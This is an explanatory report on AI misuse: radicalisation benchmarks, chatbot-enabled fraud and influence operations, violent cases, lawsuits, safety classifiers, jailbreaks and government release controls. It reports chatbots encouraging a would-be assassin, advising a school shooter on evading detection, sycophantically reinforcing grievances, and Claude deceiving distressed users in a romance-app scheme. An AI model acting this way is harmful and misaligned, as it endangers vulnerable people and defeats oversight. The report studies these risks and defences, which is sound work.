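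Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the benchmark uses long conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user who is vulnerable to radicalisation. Experts, including people who work with those leaving violent movements, check that the simulated users are realistic. Mackenzie Rice, who helped to lead the work, described the tests of 11 chatbots to Jankowicz in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026).

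Some of the simulated users look for information about extremism, and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse or give only part of an answer. Others express a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more extreme. Because the easiest way to please an angry user is to agree, the second kind of scenario tests directly for dangerous sycophancy.

A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. The foundation did not require unanimity because people disagree about when venting becomes dangerous, as Rice said its own human evaluators had. If the judges were too strict, a chatbot could score well by refusing to discuss politics with anyone who sounded angry, which might leave that person with only extremists to talk to.

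The benchmark can show which chatbots handle these conversations badly and whether a new version has improved. Its simulated users have no beliefs to change, so it can't measure how many real users would become violent.

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, September 2026) simulated both sides of the conversation with the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. One copy played a person, based on a real respondent's answers to an American social survey, while the other tried to make that character's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. The study repeated this with 3,309 characters and involved no human participants.

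The characters became more extreme on all six measures, including hostility to opponents and acceptance of violence. Reinforcing a belief the character already thought important worked better than promoting one it thought trivial. The effect also spread to related beliefs. Flattery and several other tactics worked, but none was best on every measure.

Research on human persuasion suggests that reinforcement may well work better on people too, but the simulation adds little evidence of that. Many of the "important" beliefs were mild, such as that time outdoors is good for health, and few real people would become more ready for war over that. A model may simply go along with the direction of a conversation, as a sycophantic chatbot does with its user. Seckin and colleagues argue that the spread to related beliefs counts against this explanation, but a model that plays a part well could also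 keep its answers consistent. The results are better evidence about AI agents that act for people, which a hostile agent might be able to influence.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its users show signs of serious trouble. In October 2025, it put the share showing possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week at 0.07%. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. That gives:

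0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

By the same calculation, the 0.15% of users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT amount to 1.2 million people.

The 560,000 people sent messages that contained possible signs, which is not the same as having a diagnosis. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 users, 240,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The system will also miss people who are ill but don't mention it.

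The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one in 300 people worldwide. If ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, about 2.7 million of them would have it even if the chatbot had never harmed anybody. Some users will have been unwell long before they started using ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it because they were unwell.

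The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. The weekly total could be the same even if ChatGPT made some of these people worse and persuaded others to see a doctor. To separate those effects, researchers would have to follow people from before they started using a chatbot and compare them with similar people who never used one.

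## Recorded cases of chatbot manipulation and the response to them

AI's role is easiest to establish in fraud, where an AI company's records can show what the chatbot did. It is much harder in cases of violence and suicide, because many of the people involved were at risk before they used a chatbot.

### A network of fake dating apps

The largest documented case of a hostile operator is a network of more than 20 dating apps, described in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. A studio based in China ran the apps and aimed them at Americans. It advertised them as fully human but used Claude to run about three in four of the profiles. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

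The studio ran the apps to make money, and users had to buy in-app coins to keep matching and sending messages. It instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated. It also invented likes and visitors, and tracked which users were becoming suspicious. To make the apps seem genuine, it paid real people to do what Claude could not, such as live video calls.

The personas' conversations totalled about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or up to 94 per user. If a person could write 100 such messages an hour, the studio would have needed almost 300 full-time writers. Fraudsters were posing as lovers online long before chatbots existed, so AI mainly supplied the labour. This still counts as an AI-enabled threat event because the studio intended to deceive people and could hardly have done so on this scale without AI.

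Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign of the charges or the deception. Anthropic does not report how much users spent or what happened to those in distress. It banned the accounts, alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps.

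### Influence operations

The same report covers nine influence operations, in which the organisers tried to sway public opinion while hiding who they were. The table gives Anthropic's account of each. Reach is on the six-point Breakout Scale, where 1 means the material stayed within one community on one platform.

| Who ran it | Purpose | Known scale | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking organiser in the Central African Republic | Promote Russia and attack France | Daily radio broadcasts | 4 |
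| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Shape opinion at home and abroad | Paid promotion on more than 100 channels | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Support a party that had lost power | At least 300 false stories | 3 |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Discredit the Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics | About 300 fake accounts | 3 |
| A French advertising agency | Publish slanted news for hire | About 70 fake news sites and 8,913 articles | 2 |
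| A Turkish technology company | Influence Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Win support inside Iran | Profiles drawn from over 500 channels | 2 |
| One person in Kenya | Imitate public support for a minister | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Pass off Russian claims as independent news | Four Claude accounts | Not given |

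Most of the material attracted little or no genuine interest. The operations that reached the most people used radio stations and other state outlets that already had an audience. AI let the organisers produce articles and posts cheaply, but it could not make people read them. The figures are also low partly because Anthropic can see operations being prepared and stopped several before they had time to grow.

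Anthropic also did not measure whether anyone who was reached changed their mind. The experiment on hidden persuasion described earlier suggests that few would have.

Two cases involved personal contact, which makes them more relevant to vulnerable people. The Iranian opposition operation had Claude copy a real activist's writing style from about 8,400 of his posts, then hold political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise AI was involved. In a separate surveillance case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit Uyghurs in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies and helped profile people by weaknesses a recruiter could exploit. Claude refused some of the most serious requests, including covert interrogation.

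Neither case involved a chatbot built to turn lonely people into terrorists, the kind Britain's terrorism-law reviewer has feared. GNET argues that this forecast leaps from the popularity of AI romance to something quite different.

### Users drawn to violence

In the best-known early case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 and said he had come to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied approvingly, and it later encouraged his plan. In 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

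The chatbot's encouragement is documented, but its effect is uncertain. Chail was psychotic and had already applied for military and police jobs in the hope of getting near the royal family, so the chatbot didn't give him the idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve. GNET calls his case a "singular edge-case" and warns against drawing general conclusions from it.

More recent cases mostly concern help with planning. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which someone used generative AI. In May 2025, for example, a 16-year-old who carried out a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, had used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare the attack, according to GNET.

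The centre was studying how AI helps people prepare attacks, so its count is not evidence that chatbots gave eleven people a motive. It also selected these plots because someone had used AI. As chatbot use grows in general, more attackers will use chatbots too, even if chatbots don't affect the number of attacks.

The public may know little about such a case, as with the arrest of a minor in Montreal in August 2026. The police allege that he was planning an attack on a school, may have used AI to plan it, and posted threats on Telegram, according to the RCMP's *Minor arrested on terrorism allegations* (2026). They have not named the AI system or described what it contributed. They acted on intelligence from the FBI and sought a peace bond, a court order that imposes conditions on someone without a criminal conviction. CTV News reported at the time that prosecutors had not filed charges.

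In another unproven case that month, prosecutors said that a Massachusetts teenager charged with murdering his mother and brother had used ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family (CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026)). It is unclear from that description whether he got any practical help.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The strongest public evidence that a chatbot helped an attacker concerns the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which a teenager killed eight people. A court filing made public in December quotes her conversations with ChatGPT. Associated Press' *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that the chatbot repeatedly engaged with her fantasies of mass violence. OpenAI had closed her account eight months before the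 attack because she discussed gun violence, but she signed in with another. According to the filing, she told ChatGPT why she had lost the first account, and it advised her on how to avoid detection in future.

The Associated Press follow-up report *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (2026) states that the shooter plotted the attack with ChatGPT's help. The chat logs are much better evidence than a police summary, but the people suing OpenAI chose which parts to quote, and no court has yet tested their account. Police have said they had been to her home several times over concerns about her mental health, so her chats were not the only sign of danger, and the chatbot did not necessarily cause it.

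If the quotations are accurate and complete enough to be fair, the attack probably counts as an AI-enabled threat event, because advice on avoiding detection could have helped her hide the plan from the company best placed to notice it. It could count even if she would have attacked someone without ChatGPT, a possibility the logs alone cannot rule out.

### Whether chatbots turn beliefs into violence

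Most people with radical views never act on them, and GNET suggests that this is partly because friends, relatives and colleagues push back. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't push back, which could make even someone who already holds extreme beliefs more likely to act on them, but nobody has measured how often this happens. A Hudson Institute article cautions that analysts have been wrong before when they assumed a new technology would bring mass radicalisation or violence.

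Practical help is easier to demonstrate. The monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, and 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, according to DW. Some of that information may also be available through a search engine, so the figure doesn't measure how much more capable the models would make an attacker.

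Organised groups also use chatbots. ADF Magazine reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed former Boko Haram members and found that Boko Haram and Islamic State West Africa Province had specialised units and internal training for using AI. This may be a serious threat, but it isn't manipulation by a chatbot, because these people had joined a terrorist group before they used one.

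### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. The states also say that OpenAI misled the public about its safety.

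The eight states suing OpenAI are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social networks.

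OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It also asked for rules for all AI companies.

These suits may never establish whether ChatGPT caused particular deaths, because under consumer protection law a state generally has to show only that a company misled the public about its product. A family suing over a death has to show that the chatbot contributed to it, which is much harder.

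### Character.AI

Character.AI, a companion service on which users talk to invented characters, faced several such suits. A mother in Florida sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In November 2025, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle the Florida case and several others, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

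Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. It had once been worth more than $1 billion. In early December, the company said that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. The bankruptcy is not evidence about the deaths, since a company can fail for many reasons.

A suicide soon after a conversation with a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide, or have signs of psychosis, even if it had no effect on them. At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of its 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would die by suicide each year.

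But a user's prior risk doesn't rule out harm by the chatbot or excuse the company either, since vulnerable people are easier to harm and a company that sells companionship should expect some of its users to be vulnerable. The most useful evidence in each case is the full conversation record, which can show whether the chatbot encouraged the person, discouraged them or failed to respond to warning signs.

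### Age checks

Companies need to know which users are minors to protect them. They can ask for a date of birth, but children can easily falsify it. Identity documents and photographs of the user's face are more reliable but more intrusive. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour on ChatGPT. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age.

The main objection to strict age checks is privacy, because adults must also identify themselves. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had breached a contractor and might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos, some of them submitted to prove age. Estimating age from behaviour avoids collecting documents from everybody, but the company must analyse what people do on the service.

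Banning minors completely would be simpler, but it would also exclude teenagers who use chatbots for schoolwork or for support they can't get elsewhere. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill on children's use of companion chatbots because he thought its broad restrictions could amount to a ban.

### Crisis referral and companion-chatbot laws

The same month, the governor signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots to Californians must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. A New York law in force since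 November 2025 also requires companies to refer users in crisis to help and regularly remind users that the companion isn't human.

These requirements are modest, and most companies can afford to meet them. Referral is easy to justify because a user who doesn't need it can ignore it. However, it depends on the chatbot detecting the danger, which most of the models in the experiment by Peart and colleagues failed to do when the signs were spread over a conversation. A reminder that a companion isn't human may also do little for people who already know that and are still attached to it. California's duties towards minors apply only when the company knows the user's age, so a company that never checks may avoid them.

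Neither law would have stopped the dating-app studio, which was already deceiving its customers and the app stores. AI companies, app stores and payment firms can do more than these laws against a hostile operator by closing accounts and sharing what they find. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) recommends regular channels for sharing warning signs between AI companies and social media platforms. Such sharing has worked at least once, when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan influence operation.

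### Reports to the police

A company that finds a user planning violence can close the account, tell the police or both. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers would examine conversations about harming others and might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It was not referring people at risk of harming themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows the danger of setting the threshold for reporting users to the police too high. OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police when it closed the attacker's first account, but did not see evidence of credible or imminent planning. Its monitoring had worked, but she moved to another account after the first was closed. ISD recommends that companies develop ways to intervene beyond refusing requests and closing accounts. A report to the police can lead to measures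 such as the peace bond sought in Montreal, which allows police to monitor someone and try to calm the situation before a crime takes place.

Lowering the threshold would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that its software detects 90% of them but also flags one in every 10,000 harmless users:

real attackers flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

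harmless users flagged = 100,000,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 10,000

With these invented numbers, fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged would be planning an attack. Whatever the exact numbers, most people would be flagged by mistake, as happens in screening for rare illnesses. They would include novelists, angry teenagers and people with frightening thoughts they will never act on. Human reviewers can catch many of these mistakes, but they have to read private conversations to do it. A visit from armed police can itself be dangerous for someone who is mentally ill.

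Reporting users to the police could also discourage people from seeking help. Some users confide in a chatbot because they are afraid to tell a person, and they may stop if they think the police could read what they write. They would then lose a form of support that most of the people who had used it found beneficial, according to the British survey described earlier. A sensible policy would reserve police reports for specific threats against other people and offer users in distress a way to reach a counsellor or someone they trust.

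Chatbots raise privacy concerns even when nobody reports a conversation to the police. Forty-two attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot. Character.AI has since said that users' data will pass to the buyer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s, so another company may now hold the conversations of adults who confided in Character.AI.

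## Safeguards that companies and governments place on AI models

AI companies use several layers of safeguards against misuse, because each layer can catch things that another misses. The model may be trained to refuse dangerous requests, a safety classifier may block them, and investigators may notice them later and close the user's account. Most of these safeguards work only while the company runs the model on its own computers.

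### From refusal to ban

As a first safeguard, developers train models to decline dangerous requests, such as for help in making a virus more dangerous. A model can take the whole conversation into account, so it can explain how vaccines work and still refuse a more worrying question later. But it can't check whether a user who claims to be a vaccine researcher is one, and its judgement can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

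Another safeguard is the safety classifier, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as a smaller AI system that checks both requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic uses classifiers with Fable 5, a powerful model it released to the public in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request or an answer, Fable 5 passes the request to a weaker model. Anthropic can correct a classifier without retraining the main model. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a better classifier within about two weeks, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

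A classifier catches only the kinds of content its developer built it to recognise, which is why the toxin research that Anthropic disclosed in September went largely unimpeded. Some users also look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. At the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant. It therefore tries to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and to detect successful ones quickly.

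Companies monitor accounts to detect misuse. Refusals and classifiers are mostly based on the current conversation, but investigators can examine everything an account has done and look for related accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the process. Software, staff or outside partners flag suspicious activity. Investigators then establish what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user was. The company bans the accounts and uses what it learns to improve its classifiers.

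Monitoring across conversations matters most when each one looks harmless. Anthropic reports that a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and no single session revealed the full purpose. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. So monitoring can uncover a project that a classifier misses, but often only after the user has received some help.

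Investigators also need records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and that this policy has a real downside in its dealings with customers. Businesses have good reasons not to want a supplier to store their confidential conversations.

A ban closes the accounts a company knows about, but people can come back under other names. The operators of the service that the military institute's researchers used did so within days. A ban also can't take away what a user has already made. The group in Yemen, for example, had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

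AI companies can help each other by sharing warnings, because one company may see only part of a scheme. The studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. A company that supplied only the pictures would have had little reason to suspect fraud. Governments can also compare a warning with intelligence that no company has.

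### Missed attacks and false alarms

A safeguard can fail by missing an attack or by blocking legitimate work, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 9 | 1 |
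| Legitimate requests | About 1,000 | About 999,000 |

Suppose a company's classifier screens a million requests to an AI model, ten of them malicious. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate requests, or about 1,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged requests are malicious, because malicious requests are so rare. If the company made the classifier strict enough to catch the tenth malicious request, and it then wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate requests, there would be about 10,000 false alarms.

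False alarms also occur when companies report users to the police, but a blocked request does much less harm than a visit from armed officers. A company can therefore accept far more false alarms from a classifier that blocks requests. How many it should accept depends on the subject. Blocking ten thousand harmless requests might be reasonable if it stops one serious attempt to make a pathogen, but not if it stops one offensive poem.

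Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". When Fable 5 launched, the margin was so wide that the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules with help from outside experts and retrained it. In August it reported that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, so people could get help with tasks such as understanding their symptoms or laboratory results.

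The reduction in blocked requests makes the model much more convenient to use, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the classifier misses, since a classifier that blocked nothing would reduce blocked requests by 100%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research. Fable 5 continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unusable for professional biology.

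### Access for vetted users

Even a better classifier can't fully separate legitimate research from hostile research, because the two can look alike. A drug company and a poisoner might send an AI model the same request. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

In September 2026, Anthropic called trusted-user programmes "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities", because a classifier could not stop weapon makers from doing work like that in its two toxin cases without also stopping drug developers. In such a programme, the company checks the user and their institution and keeps enough data to detect misuse. Classifiers would still restrict the most dangerous content.

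Anthropic and OpenAI already run several programmes of this kind. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes its most capable model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which only vetted organisations can use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised biology model that has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September. For access to its general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants about their organisation and how they plan to use the models.

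Vetting should work well against a novice with no plausible reason to study dangerous viruses, but it is less reliable against insiders and state programmes. The users in the biological cases Anthropic disclosed were working scientists, at least one at a credible institution, so a credentials check alone might have let them in. To exclude them, a company would also have to judge their government or funding source. Independent researchers and small laboratories may struggle to qualify even when there is no reason to suspect them.

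### Open-weight models

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids most of these safeguards and can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for another purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

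Licence terms offer little protection, because a developer can't easily enforce them against people it can't identify. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

Abilities can also spread from closed models to open ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to models trained this way, and its research found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if few of the exchanges concern those subjects. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation,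 but its point about safeguards would apply to distillation by any developer.

The main proposals for open-weight models apply before release, since nobody can recall a model afterwards. Özcan and colleagues recommend releasing models in tiers, with full openness only if there is credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks enough. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI also encourages safeguards before release and clear information for later users. Zhang wants developers to specify the relevant threat actors before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the developers of the virus-designing models did.

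Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger's warning that present tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If regulators demanded proof of safety under these proposals, they might have to block every powerful open-weight model, including harmless ones. That would be a loss, because open models keep a few companies from controlling AI and let more researchers look for flaws.

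One developer's restraint also achieves little if another releases a similar model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other leading open-weight models did about as well. Until developers or governments agree on a common limit, much of the protection will have to come from defences that don't depend on the model, such as DNA screening.

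### Early access for the US government

US policy has so far concentrated on closed models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to models. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together, so that organisations such as infrastructure companies could use the models to strengthen their defences first.

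The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order doesn't mention biological tests, so a model could be dangerous in biology and still fall outside the framework. Thirty days is also too short for a laboratory trial.

Trump's AI framework does not cover open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that voluntary cooperation was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

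### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

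The government acted after learning of the Amazon report. Anthropic disputed that the report showed a serious danger, saying that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 and that every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit one. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have mostly heard Anthropic's side.

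Early access would not necessarily have prevented the dispute. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but they had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it.

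On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to give the government more access to important new models and their safeguards before release, and to tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse.

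### Whether this amounts to licensing

The executive order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and expects courts would quickly stop any attempt.

Critics with quite different politics think the government created a licensing system anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both cite OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls, the company released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

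Both sides can be right, because one is describing the law and the other how companies behave. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, which gave it a strong reason to ask for permission. These events show that the government can control a release, but it may not do so routinely. They involved only two companies within a month, and the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models.

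The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so it is hard to tell what has happened since. De Mooy (2026) criticised this secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether a developer may decline to take part without punishment.

An ordinary licensing system would at least publish its criteria and allow appeals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use such informal power to favour a political ally or a company his family had invested in.

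Many of the critics accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic supports such a power if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It would apply the same protections to open-weight models, which the government would have to restrict before release.

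## How seriously governments and experts rate each threat

Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, considers biological weapons the most worrying misuse of AI, but says AI is already changing cyberattacks. The latest US intelligence assessment gives both dangers less prominence. No major expert survey has directly compared pathogens, infrastructure attacks and chatbot manipulation.

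### The three threats compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the cases and tests described earlier.

| | Engineered pathogens | Infrastructure attacks | Chatbot manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of serious harm in the next year or two | Low | High, though AI's part may stay hidden | Already happening, mostly as fraud |
| Worst case | Millions of deaths in many countries | Long power or water cuts across a region, with many deaths | A mass killing, or lesser harm to a great many people |
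| Speed | Slow to prepare and to notice, then fast | Minutes or hours once the attacker is ready | Usually weeks or months |
| Reversibility | Very low if the disease spreads | Usually high, unless machinery is wrecked | Ranges from a lost payment to a death |
| Attribution | Hard | Suspicion often comes quickly and proof slowly | Chat records show what was said, but not what it caused |

Richard Horne of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that his agency had managed more than 200 cyber incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, or about four a week, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That figure covers incidents with and without AI, and an incident does not necessarily interrupt a service.

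The worst case for infrastructure depends on who attacks. A criminal gang wants a ransom and has little reason to keep the power off for weeks, but a state at war might have one. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China has built the means to severely disrupt American networks during a conflict, and that the United States has neither adequate defences nor a credible deterrent. A long power cut in winter could kill many people, but unlike a contagious disease, it would not keep spreading after the attacker had stopped.

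Infrastructure attacks are also easier to notice and undo than the release of an engineered pathogen. Operators can see a drop in water pressure within minutes, and Ukrainian engineers restored power within about six hours after the 2015 cyberattack. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once it is released, and much of the harm may be unavoidable by the time anyone responds, so preparation matters even more for biological threats.

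Biological attacks are hard to attribute. Al Mauroni, a Pentagon analyst during the anthrax attacks of 2001, recalls in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (2026) that many people suspected al-Qaeda, which had attacked the United States a month earlier. The FBI eventually blamed an American scientist. Retaliation based on the first suspicion could have punished the wrong people.

Cyber investigators can often form a view sooner about who was responsible. The NCSC linked about 75% of its 200 incidents to states, but a link isn't proof and doesn't show whether the hackers used AI. With chatbots, the difficulty is showing that the AI changed what the person did.

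### The MI5 director's warning

McCallum, the head of MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to Britain on 13 October 2026. He said the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he also said this potential had not yet been realised. He did not announce that MI5 had found such a plot.

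He described cyberattacks as a present problem, saying that AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders". Reuters reports that MI5 had also caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods. This is evidence of intent and suggests that AI is becoming a normal part of planning an attack. It doesn't show that AI made the attackers more capable, because MI5 has not said whether they learned anything they could not have found with a search engine.

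McCallum worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI. The tests on simulated networks support this concern quite well for cyberattacks. The evidence for biology is weaker. The main laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices, although it used models from 2025.

Much of the speech was about hostile states. McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one" and said that MI5's caseload of state threats had quadrupled in a decade. In that setting, AI matters mainly because it could make Britain's existing enemies more effective.

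He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that MI5 will house the centre, which brings together experts from several organisations. Its assessments will draw on all available sources, secret and public, to "separate the bluster from the realities". British intelligence agencies are also working with the AI Security Institute to keep ahead of people who want to misuse AI.

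Such a centre could fill a gap if it combined AI companies' records with secret intelligence. Cases like the five that Anthropic disclosed in September require both. It is too early to judge the centre's work, and outsiders may never be able to if its assessments stay secret.

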